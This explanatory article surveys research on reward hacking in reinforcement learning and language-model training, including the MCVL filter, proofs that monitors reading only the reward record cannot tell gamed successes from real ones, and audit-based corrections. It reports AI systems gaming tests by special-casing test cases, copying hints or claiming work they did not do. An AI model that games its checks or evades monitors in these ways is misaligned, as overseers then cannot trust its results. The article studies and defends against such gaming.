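When the whole group games the tests, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, but the advantages are still zero when all the rewards are equal. In the row above, the one attempt that did not cheat receives the strongest correction, which is the same reversal as in the boat's channel.

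Advantage can be zero even when the answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group whose attempts nearly all get the same score contributes almost nothing to training, however many of them were wrong. The same is true of a group that mixes honest and gamed passes. *PAPO* (2026) gives a milder example from reasoning tasks, where a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess at the right answer receive the same advantage.

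A rising share of unanimous groups can't serve as an alarm either, because ordinary learning also produces it. In one training run that PAPO reports, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found a similar trend in agents that operate phone apps. Some groups became unanimous because the agent consistently succeeded on a task, and others because it consistently failed.

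Developers worry about unanimous groups mainly because these groups waste computing time. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses one remedy, which restores a training signal by adding artificial zero-reward attempts to a group in which every attempt passed. Adding one zero to 8 passes gives each pass an advantage of about +0.33. If all 8 had gamed the tests, training would start rewarding the exploit again, because the added zero gives no information about which passes were real.

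### An estimate that predates the exploit

The boat's prediction errors shrank because the critic kept learning. If its operators had frozen the critic after the runs without gaming, the loop's estimated value would have stayed at 4, and every visit would have produced an error of +0.6. A monitor like the one for radio networks could then flag the loop as easily in the hundredth episode as in the first.

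Like an alarm on high rewards, a frozen critic would flag genuine progress as well as specification gaming. To tell them apart, a monitor can use the old estimate to judge the behaviour the new reward would lead to.

This idea comes from theoretical work on agents that can rewrite their own goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent will not change its utility function (the measure of how good outcomes are) if it uses its current utility function to judge the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) analyses agents that can change their goals or their future policy, and argues that designers who overlook this possibility are likely to give an agent a faulty value function.

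In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea into a working filter on training data. Their method, MCVL, applies to agents that learn by sampling past steps from a memory called a replay buffer. Each step records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL filters which new steps enter the buffer.

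The agent has two learned predictors. A reward model predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a critic predicts the return that follows. When an observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set amount, MCVL runs a check:

1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, 5,000 by default in the simpler tasks. One copy learns from the existing buffer and the other also learns from the new step.
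2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with the current reward model and critic, which it keeps frozen during the comparison. The score is the predicted reward over a fixed number of steps plus the critic's estimate of what follows.
4. It admits the new step if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

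One of the test tasks shows why this can work. The agent moves a box by stepping on arrows and is supposed to move it upwards. A cell planted at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points, so the highest-scoring strategy is to keep pushing the box down onto it. The copy that learns from the 5-point step adopts this strategy. The frozen reward model was never trained on the 5-point reward, so it scores the downward policy below the upward one, and MCVL discards the step.

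An early version of the method made only one forecast and compared it with the current policy. Opryshko and colleagues found that the forecast sometimes won only because the copy had trained for longer. Giving both copies the same training removes that advantage.

The length of the forecast also matters. When the researchers compared the policy before and after a single update, the filter did not reliably prevent gaming. The policy changed only after the critic began to give the exploit a higher value, and by then both the critic and the reward model scored it favourably. The same process removed the surprise in the boat example. The longer forecast avoids it by training the copies while the estimates used for scoring stay fixed.

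### What the guarantee requires

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the filter works within a margin set by the accuracy of its scores. They assume that the frozen score of any policy under comparison is within ε of its true expected return, as the designers would measure it. Under that assumption, MCVL rejects any new step if learning from it would make the policy worse by more than 2ε, and accepts any step that would improve the policy by more than 2ε.

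The factor of 2 arises because the two scores can be wrong in opposite directions. If ε is 0.5 and the true returns are 2.5 with the new step and 4 without it, the first score is at most 3 and the second is at least 3.5, so the ranking is correct. If the true returns were 3.2 and 4, the scores could be 3.7 and 3.5, and MCVL would accept the harmful step.

The guarantee covers one decision at a time, and its main assumption is demanding. The value of ε measures error against the true objective, which the agent never observes. If ε_R is the reward model's largest error on any single step and ε_Q is the critic's largest error, then with accurate simulation ε is at most

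ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q,

where n is the number of steps in each scored run. The simpler tasks used a discount factor of 0.95 and, by default, 30 steps, so an error of 0.1 in the reward model can add almost 1.6 to ε. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because the two scores share the same predictors and many of their errors cancel.

### Four gridworlds and three control tasks

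The researchers tested MCVL on four gridworlds, which are small worlds of square cells, and three simulated control tasks. The other gridworlds offered different exploits:

- In one, the shortest route crosses a cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present.
- In another, the agent should water tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- The last has a switch that changes the reward for collecting rocks from −1 to +10, although the designers still want diamonds.

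In the control tasks, the exploits imitated tampering or faulty sensors. A robot arm could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps, and two simulated runners received bonuses when they triggered a sensor fault at high speed.

Across 10 runs per task, ordinary agents learned the exploits. MCVL agents performed about as well on the true objective as agents trained directly on the true reward. They also kept improving after the initial training, so the filter did more than freeze a safe policy. In a version of the box task where the 5 points did not conflict with moving the box up, MCVL admitted every step. A simpler filter that discarded every step with a surprising reward also lost useful experience, so it failed to reach the best performance.

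A comparison without the filter suggests that much of the benefit comes from the early estimate itself. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed reward. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but true performance collapsed in the supervisor task. In one run with a simulated runner, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, which had become a new proxy. Its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

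MCVL's main practical drawback is slower training, which took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as usual on the control tasks. The experiments used only planted exploits, in tasks far simpler than writing software, so the results don't show how well the filter would work for a language model.

### Starting data without gaming

MCVL needs some experience that contains no gaming to train its first reward model and critic. For the gridworlds, the researchers built a safe version of each task with the exploit removed. For the control tasks, they used random actions, which were very unlikely to trigger the exploits. In the box task, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to avoid gaming. Without this training, MCVL gamed the task as the ordinary agent did.

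The starting data must also resemble the real task. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors on screen from 1 to 10, a purely visual change, the filter became less consistent because the reward model's predictions were often wrong. In the tomato task, the filter worked only when the scoring runs used a simulation that tracked the tomatoes' real state. Otherwise, the bucket's illusion would have affected the scores too.

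Even clean data may not be enough to catch specification gaming. Opryshko and colleagues name the original boat race as a case their method would miss. A reward model can learn from honest races that hitting a target earns 1 point. A target in the lagoon also earns 1 point, so the observed reward matches the prediction and the step enters the buffer without a check. Forcing the check would not help, because the loop would still get the higher frozen score. At γ = 0.9, the predicted return is more than 9.5 for 30 steps in the loop and about 4.1 for an honest run.

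The 2ε guarantee is not useful here either. The true reward in the lagoon is 0, so the reward model's error there is 1. With the gridworld settings, ε could then be as large as 15.7, which would make the margin 31.4. A policy that earns between 0 and 1 point per step has a discounted return of at most 20 at those settings, so even the largest possible change would fall within the margin. The honest races contained no gaming, but nothing in their rewards showed that finishing mattered more than hitting targets.

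## Why the reward record cannot tell a gamed success from a real one

The rewards from the honest boat races fit two goals, finishing the race and hitting as many targets as possible. Two mathematical results show that this problem is general. One is about agents that try to do well despite unreliable rewards, and the other is about monitors that can read everything a training run produces. Both proofs compare situations that look identical to the agent or monitor but require opposite responses.

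### A world and its mirror

Everitt and colleagues model an environment in which every state has two rewards, both between 0 and 1. The true reward measures what the designers want, but the agent receives only the observed reward. For each state, a corruption function maps every possible true reward to an observed reward. In the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor, the observed reward is 1 whatever the true reward is.

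They measure performance by regret, which is the true return of the best possible policy minus the true return that the agent earned. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world it might face. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, each policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have. The proof takes four steps:

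1. Take any world and build its mirror. A state with true reward r in the original has true reward 1 − r in the mirror. The mirror's corruption function undoes this reversal and then applies the original corruption, so every state has the same observed reward in both worlds.
2. The agent chooses its actions from the states and observed rewards it has seen so far. These are the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
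3. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. If the agent earns a true return of G over T steps in the original, it earns T − G in the mirror.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can earn in the original. The agent's regret there is M − G. The best return in the mirror is T − m, so its regret there is (T − m) − (T − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

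M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

Suppose the house robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes, with an observed reward of 1 per step for either activity. In one world only the cakes have true value, and in a second world only the shower does. If the robot spends k steps in the shower, its regret is k in the first world and 100 − k in the second. An even split minimizes its worst-case regret, at 50 in both worlds. A monitor that sees only the states and observed rewards cannot distinguish the two worlds either, so it flags the shower in both or in neither, and is wrong in one of them.

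Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if corruption can take any form, the observed reward need not have any connection with the true one. The practical question is how much designers must assume to escape the problem. Another of their theorems shows that some generous assumptions are not enough. It assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that high true rewards are common, and that as few as two states may be corrupt. It also assumes that the agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward rather than maximising it for its own sake.

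Once this agent has explored every state, it stays in the one it believes is best. But its observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. If the highest possible reward is 1 and n states might be corrupt, the agent's average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for 10 such states.

An agent may be unable to tell whether a reward is corrupt even when there are only two states, each reward is 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). It can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't narrow this down, because the agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state. To make cross-checks possible, Everitt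 and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state's reward while in another state.

### One training run under many answer keys

Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit for language models trained with a pass-or-fail verifier. An answer key, which the training procedure never consults, determines which responses are actually correct. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so a key compatible with the verifier must mark every rejected response wrong but can mark each accepted response right or wrong. Ten distinct accepted responses therefore have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, compatible keys.

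The monitor in this proof can read every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the parameters). It lacks only information about correctness from sources other than the verifier.

The proof compares two training runs. In one, the key marks every accepted response right, so there is no gaming. In the other, the key marks some accepted responses wrong.

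1. Start both runs from the same model and fix all the random choices in advance. The two records are the same at the start.
2. Suppose the records are still the same after some number of steps. Both runs then draw the same prompt and produce the same response. The verifier gives the same verdict, since it does not use the key, and training makes the same update. The records therefore remain the same after the next step, and by repetition after every step.
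3. A monitor that reads only the record makes the same decision in both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the run without gaming. If it stays silent, it misses the gaming in the other run.

When averaged over the random choices, the record has the same probability distribution under both keys. The monitor's detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate. If it raises an alarm in 30% of runs with gaming, it also raises one in 30% of the matching runs without gaming. A longer run does not help, because the argument applies at every step.

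### Two accepted answers and one rejected answer

For example, a model might have only three possible answers to a programming problem, giving A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The verifier accepts A and B and rejects C. The model has one adjustable number for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Moya and colleagues use a model of this kind to illustrate how gaming grows.

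Training adjusts the three numbers to raise the acceptance rate. A single large update, with a step size of 5, changes the probabilities to about 66%, 29% and 5%. The effect on the true objective depends on the answer key.

| Answer key | Correct answers, before → after | Gamed share of accepted answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both right | 90% → 95% | 0% → 0% |
| Only A right | 60% → 66% | 33% → 30% |
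| Only B right | 30% → 29% | 67% → 70% |

The logged numbers are the same in every row, including the rise in acceptance rate from 90% to 95%. If both answers are right, this rise is ordinary progress. If only B is right, it is reward hacking by the formal definition, because the proxy has risen while the true objective has fallen. A fourth key compatible with these numbers marks both answers wrong, so the model never had a correct answer to learn from.

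Moya and colleagues ran the same comparison with a small neural network, scoring a single training run under three compatible keys. Correctness rose under two keys and eventually fell under the third.

### Finding gamed outputs and suppressing them

Knowing that gaming occurs doesn't show which outputs are gamed. The keys "only A right" and "only B right" both involve gaming, but they give opposite labels to the accepted answers. If a monitor labels A right 80% of the time, its error rate on A is 20% when only A is right and 80% when only B is right. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

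Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the reward record can tell whether any accepted response is correct or gamed. They start with a key under which the model produces both correct and gamed responses, then reverse its label on every accepted response. The reversed key is also compatible with the verifier and leaves the record unchanged.

In the three-answer example, knowing exactly what share of accepted answers were gamed would show which answer is right. Before the update, A makes up two-thirds of accepted answers, so if a third were gamed, A must be the right one. But that figure would have to come from outside the record, and it would not help if A and B were equally common.

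A controller that reads only the training record can't guarantee what Moya and colleagues call selective control, meaning that the probability of gamed responses falls while the probability of correct ones does not. This is so even if the controller doesn't have to identify each case of gaming. If only response A is correct, B must become less likely and A must not, and the reverse holds if only B is correct. The controller makes the same update in both cases, so it can't guarantee that it will meet both requirements.

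The same limit applies to penalties that developers add to the training objective. Moya and colleagues simulated gradient regularisation, which penalises policies whose reward changes sharply when the parameters change slightly. They scored the updates under two opposite keys for which accepted responses were gamed. With no penalty, every recorded update was selective under one key and none was under the other. With the strongest penalty they tried, none was selective under the first key and fewer than a quarter were under the other. Adjusting the penalty changed which accepted responses lost probability, but no one could tell from the training data whether those were the gamed ones. Their own correction gets the missing labels from audits of accepted responses.

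### When the gamed share grows

Whether gaming spreads depends on how training on one kind of response affects the others. Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth climb towards a higher acceptance rate. They divide responses into correct (G), gamed (H) and rejected (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which points in the direction that raises this logarithm fastest. If q is the gamed share, it grows exactly when

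(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term on the left is the leakage from correctness to gaming. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also tend to favour gamed responses over correct ones. For example, learning to read the test file more closely could help a model write correct code, but it could help even more with special-casing the tests. Leakage can also be negative, and then it works against gaming.

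The term on the right, the hack bias, is never negative. It increases with the gamed share because gamed responses influence training in proportion to how often they occur. Gaming can therefore make further gaming more likely, although the gradients also change during training and may stop the growth.

In the three-answer example, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the gamed share grows when it is above one half and shrinks when it is below. It therefore rose from 67% to 70% when only B was right and fell from 33% to 30% when only A was right.

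Correct responses can become more common even as the gamed share grows, if the acceptance rate rises fast enough. When only B is right, the higher acceptance rate alone would have raised the share of correct answers by about 1.6 percentage points, but the larger gamed share lowered it by about 3.1 points, for a net fall of 1.5.

Moya and colleagues found all of these patterns in simulations with more prompts and responses. In runs that began with the same acceptance rate, correctness rose throughout when the initial gamed share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. At 30%, changing only the characteristics of the rejected responses also changed the outcome. Positive leakage made correctness fall early, while strongly negative leakage prevented any fall during the period they examined. The acceptance rate rose in every case.

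*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found no growth in false successes when small language models were trained on real programming tasks. These were programs that passed the tasks' original tests and earned the reward but failed a larger, separate set. One set of training runs used the original tests, about three per task, and another used the larger set, about 105 per task. Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded attempts that were false successes stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new exploits.

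Zhang did not measure leakage or hack bias. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer runs might behave differently. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the larger test set. An audit of one model family found that about 48% of the disputed programs were definitely wrong. The training reward was still misleading, because in that family it was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the larger set, while the resulting models' pass rates on other tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

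### Random errors and repeated errors

Some research suggests that training can work even with a faulty verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that make random mistakes. In the paper's theoretical model, wrong answers die out as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one and the system being trained sometimes produces right answers at the start.

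Suppose such a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Right answers earn an average reward of 0.9, and wrong ones earn 0.2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, explains that the training signal is scaled by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In this example the factor is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

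This is consistent with Moya and colleagues, because their verifier makes the same mistake every time, as the lagoon's reward did. A wrong program that passes a fixed test suite therefore gets the same average reward as a correct program, 1. For random errors, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) derives corrections to the training signal from a model of how the errors arise. Developers who use such a correction need to know that the errors are random, and they may not be able to learn this from the verdicts alone.

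Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training language models on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Errors that accepted wrong answers in a consistent pattern did more damage, and the amount depended on the pattern:

- When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word. Its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect verifier.
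- When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code and inventing the output. Its accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.
- When the verifier accepted answers that were close enough to the right one, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50. This left little for the model to learn from, and accuracy again levelled off too low.

Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. An error rate measured before training therefore does not reliably predict how much harm the errors will do.

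### What outside knowledge adds

The limits that Moya and colleagues prove are worst-case. No monitor that uses only the record can give a guarantee that holds under every compatible key, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task. Knowledge of the task can rule out some keys, and if it rules out the keys that the proofs compare, the proofs no longer apply.

Suppose the programming problem asks for a function that sorts any list. Answer A sorts the list, and answer B returns stored outputs for the lists in the tests. Both answers earn 1, so the scores don't distinguish them. But the record also contains the code, and anyone who knows what sorting means can read it and rule out every key that marks B right. Logged text can therefore help a reader tell apart answers with the same score. This is consistent with the theorem, since the reader's understanding of sorting did not come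 from the training run.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show that knowing how true rewards vary between states can also help detect corrupt rewards. They assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, and that corrupt states break this rule more than uncorrupted ones do. In one of their gridworlds, a corner cell with a true reward of 6 shows a reward of 11. The cell beside it has a reward of 7, so the rewards differ by 4 over a distance of 1, which breaks the rule.

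The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule and marks them as corrupt, one at a time, until the remaining states are consistent. In this gridworld, an ordinary agent went to the corrupt corners and averaged a true reward of 48. An agent that used the algorithm averaged 64, the same as one trained on the true rewards, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes.

The assumption of gradual change would not rule out a mirror world by itself, because reversing a smooth reward function gives another smooth one. The assumption about corrupt states rules it out, because most states in the mirror world would be corrupt, yet their observed rewards would still fit well with those of their neighbours. For a similar reason, the method cannot help with the simplified boat race, where the lagoon's targets give the same reward as any others.

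### The test for an independent signal

A useful monitor needs an independent signal, a measurement that differs between real and gamed successes even when both received the same reward. Researchers can test a candidate signal by comparing how often the monitor would flag real and gamed successes with equal rewards. If the two rates are equal, a flag provides no information about gaming.

How useful a monitor's alarms are depends on how much more often it flags gamed outputs than real ones. Suppose 160 of 1,000 accepted outputs are gamed. A monitor that flags 80% of gamed outputs and 5% of real ones raises 128 correct alarms and 42 false ones, so 75% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that flags 5% of both kinds raises 8 correct alarms and 42 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct, which is no better than choosing outputs at random.

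In a simple case, the usual reward-based measurements fail to distinguish a gamed success from a real one. One coding attempt solves the problem and another games the tests. Both earn nothing until the final check, which they pass for a reward of 1. Rewards are not discounted, and the critic has already learned that both kinds of attempt lead to a pass.

| Measurement | Honest attempt | Gamed attempt |
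|---|---|---|
| Reward at the check | 1 | 1 |
| Return of the episode | 1 | 1 |
| Value just before the check | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal-difference error at the check | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The advantages that GRPO uses in place of a critic also do not distinguish gamed successes from real ones. Zhang points out that a right and a wrong program in the same group get the same advantage if both pass.

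In other cases, these measurements can differ between gamed and real successes. The looping boat and the boat that raced as intended had different returns, but only because their rewards differed. A critic that has never seen an exploit may produce a large error when the exploit passes, but an unfamiliar real solution could produce the same error because, as with a frozen critic, the error measures novelty rather than correctness.

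A value estimate can distinguish a gamed success from a real one if the critic learns from something other than the proxy reward, such as the human labels that Gokmen and colleagues used. Reading the code can also reveal the difference if the reader understands the task well enough to recognise the shortcut.

The reward record alone is not enough to confirm that a signal is independent. The test requires some successes already known to be real and others known to be gamed, and the result may not hold for exploits missing from that sample.

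## Checking a sample of successes against the real goal

The most direct signal independent of reward is an audit, in which someone checks individual outputs against the true objective. An auditor could watch a recording of the boat to see whether it finished the race, or read a sorting program to see whether it sorts. Checking every output would take too much work, but a sample can show whether gaming occurs and roughly how common it is.

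### How many successes to check

The sample has to come from outputs that the verifier accepted, because a gamed success is by definition one of those. If the verifier accepts half of all outputs, sampling from all of them would waste about half of the audits on outputs that cannot be gamed successes.

If a fraction q of accepted outputs are gamed and an auditor picks n accepted outputs at random, the probability that the sample contains no gamed output is (1 − q)ⁿ. If 5% are gamed and the auditor picks 60, this probability is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

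| Gamed share of accepted outputs | Chance that 60 audits find none | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | 5 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

For small shares, the number in the last column is close to 3 divided by the share. Similarly, if no audits find gaming, the upper limit on the gamed share is about 3 divided by the number of audits. After 60 clean audits, a developer can be about 95% confident that the gamed share is below 5%, but it could still be 1% or 2%. If 200 audits find 10 gamed outputs, the best estimate is 5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%.

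The number of audits needed to find a gamed pass varies a great deal between models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined whether AI agents had done the work behind their answers on 97 tasks. It found gaming in 1 of 22 recorded passes for Anthropic's Opus and 10 of 21 for OpenAI's GPT-Sol. At those rates, an auditor would need to check about 65 passes for Opus, but only 5 for GPT-Sol, to have a 95% chance of finding a gamed one. The figure for Opus is very uncertain, since 1 in 22 is compatible with a true share from under 1% to over 20%.

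### Evidence from outside the state

An audit helps because its result does not depend on the conditions that produced the reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse this property as decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state's reward from outside that state. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen how much reward showering should get.

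This resolves the earlier example with two states, at most one of them corrupt, where ordinary feedback left three possible pairs of true rewards. Suppose the agent can now observe both states' rewards from either state, and sees (0, 1) each time. An observation can be wrong only if the agent makes it from a corrupt state. Any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

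Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other and at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place known to be free of corruption, such as a laboratory.
- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q different states.

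Under the second condition, the agent takes a majority vote among its observations. If q is 2, at most two of five observations are wrong, so the majority is correct. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret per step can approach zero.

The proof's upper bound on learning time is too large to guarantee fast learning. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, where the agent needs at most 10 steps on average to get from one state to another, the bound is more than 10¹⁹ steps.

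Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if no state is corrupt. Occasional careful human evaluations are close to an audit. Everitt and colleagues argue that these evaluations could meet the first condition, because people could give them while the agent is back in the laboratory.

Their theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent makes an observation. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but less so for a person who misjudges a certain kind of output wherever they see it. If most auditors misjudge that output in the same way, their majority vote will also be wrong.

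### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues use audits to change what a model learns. Their method, projected audit correction, adds a term to each training update:

1. The model generates a batch of responses, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one.
2. The training program selects each accepted response for audit with a known probability ρ, and the auditor labels it correct or gamed.
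3. For each gamed response found, the program computes the change in the model's parameters that would most increase the response's probability, then divides it by ρ. If ρ is one quarter, each such response counts four times, to make up for those that escaped audit. The average over the whole batch, with zeros for all other responses, estimates h, the direction that raises the total probability of gaming fastest.
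4. The program estimates g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and removes the part of h that lies along it. This leaves h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g.
5. It multiplies the remainder by a strength λ and subtracts it from the ordinary update.

The method is named for the projection in step 4, which removes part of h. Subtracting all of h would push against gaming, but it could also make correct responses less likely, because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters. After the projection, a small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted response is either correct or gamed, so any probability the correction takes from gamed responses goes to correct ones.

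The earlier example with three answers shows the effect. The model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the verifier accepts A and B. Suppose audits reveal that only B is right. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities initially change at these rates per unit of training:

| Source of change | Correct answer (B) | Gamed answer (A) | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward | −0.0018 | +0.0144 | +0.0126 |
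| Audit correction | +0.0386 | −0.0386 | 0 |
| Both together | +0.0368 | −0.0242 | +0.0126 |

The correction must be strong enough to overcome the verifier's reward for gaming. In this example, λ must exceed about 0.19 before A becomes less likely. Moya and colleagues prove that if the correction stays strong enough throughout a period of training, the gamed share is at most the sum of an exponentially decaying term and a remainder that depends on how strongly the verifier's reward continues to reinforce gaming.

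### A verifier that checked two digits

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a sequence of six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct final pair but a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

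Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. At that point, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the model's answers to test prompts, and 30.5% were correct. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 16 responses in each round, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

| Training method | Accepted answers | Correct answers |
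|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (GRPO) | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Auditing a quarter gave slightly better results than auditing half, probably by chance, since results at the lower audit rates varied by several points between seeds.

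The projection made less difference than the audits. When all accepted answers were audited, the version without projection reached 98.4% correctness, compared with 97.2% with it. But the version with projection learned faster. After five rounds, it averaged 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% without it.

The theorem behind the method makes the strong assumptions that the audits cover every gamed response the model has any chance of producing and that every label is right. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact gradient.

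The experiment relaxed the coverage assumption by auditing at random, which gives an unbiased estimate of h as long as every accepted response has a known, positive chance of selection. If auditors always skipped very long programs, for example, the estimate would omit any gaming in those programs. In a simulation with a neural network and a small fixed set of audited responses, gaming remained common until the set covered more of the gamed responses.

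The experiment kept the assumption about labels, because a program that knew the right answers supplied them. Human auditors make mistakes, and systematic ones would distort the correction. If auditors always passed one type of gamed response, that type would contribute nothing to h. If they mistook a type of correct response for gaming, the correction would push the model away from responses of that type.

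### Where to spend a limited budget

A sample large enough to detect gaming may be too small to stop it during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied this problem with two small language models, one solving programming problems and the other arithmetic puzzles. They began the experiments when about a quarter of attempts were gamed, and used a stronger automatic check in place of an auditor.

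In the programming task, a third of accepted attempts could be audited. Without audits, 53% of attempts were gamed in the last 10 of 40 training steps. Auditing single attempts at random, with a penalty for each gamed one found, left the rate between 46% and 56% across three runs. A different way of choosing audits brought gaming close to zero within about ten steps, using roughly half as many audits.

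The successful method starts with the groups with the fewest accepted attempts, because GRPO gives a rare pass a large advantage. In a group of 16, a gamed attempt has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, but 0.56 if it is one of 12. Catching the lone pass therefore removes much more encouragement for gaming.

The size of the penalty also matters. An accepted attempt received 3.5 points and an ordinary failure received 0.5. If a gamed attempt is also lowered to 0.5, a group containing only gamed and failed attempts has equal rewards and contributes nothing to training, while gaming in unaudited groups still receives its full reward. Li and colleagues instead gave each gamed attempt they caught −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. This reverses the original advantages, so training pushes away from gaming as hard as it would have pushed towards it. When they used 0.5 with a fixed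 number of low-pass groups, gaming remained at 46%, but with −2.5 it almost disappeared.

Even this method required auditing a substantial share of accepted attempts. Auditing 10% left gaming at 40% and 45% in two runs, while auditing 20% suppressed it in both.

These results are consistent with the success of random audits in Moya and colleagues' experiment, because that method gives each gamed response more weight when audits are rarer. Li and colleagues found that random audits with similar weighting could also suppress gaming in the arithmetic task. However, accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with their targeted method, apparently because large weights on a few audited attempts make the updates noisy. Li and colleagues also tried the projected correction, but its original form made the model collapse after one step, so they adapted it.

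Targeted audits give a biased estimate of how common gaming is. In the first five steps of the programming task, 55% to 63% of targeted audits found gaming, compared with 44% to 46% of audits in randomly chosen groups. A developer who wants to measure gaming as well as reduce it needs a separate random sample.

### Auditors who share the verifier's mistake

The arithmetic so far assumes that an auditor recognises every gamed output. If 5% of accepted outputs are gamed and the auditor recognises 60% of those, each random audit has a 3% chance of finding one. The chance that 60 audits find nothing rises from 4.6% to about 16%. If the auditor misses the same kinds of gaming as the verifier, even thousands of audits may find nothing.

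This is a particular concern when the auditor is a language model, because it may have learned the same misconceptions as the model that sets the reward. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmark questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models were more accurate. Coming from the same company raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points, so using an auditor from a different company may not make it much more independent.

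*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested such a switch by replacing an auditing model with one from a different family. The number of correct verdicts rose from 156 to 164, a difference that chance could explain. When the audited verdict and a separate judge's verdict were both wrong, they matched about three times in five, compared with one time in three for independent random choices.

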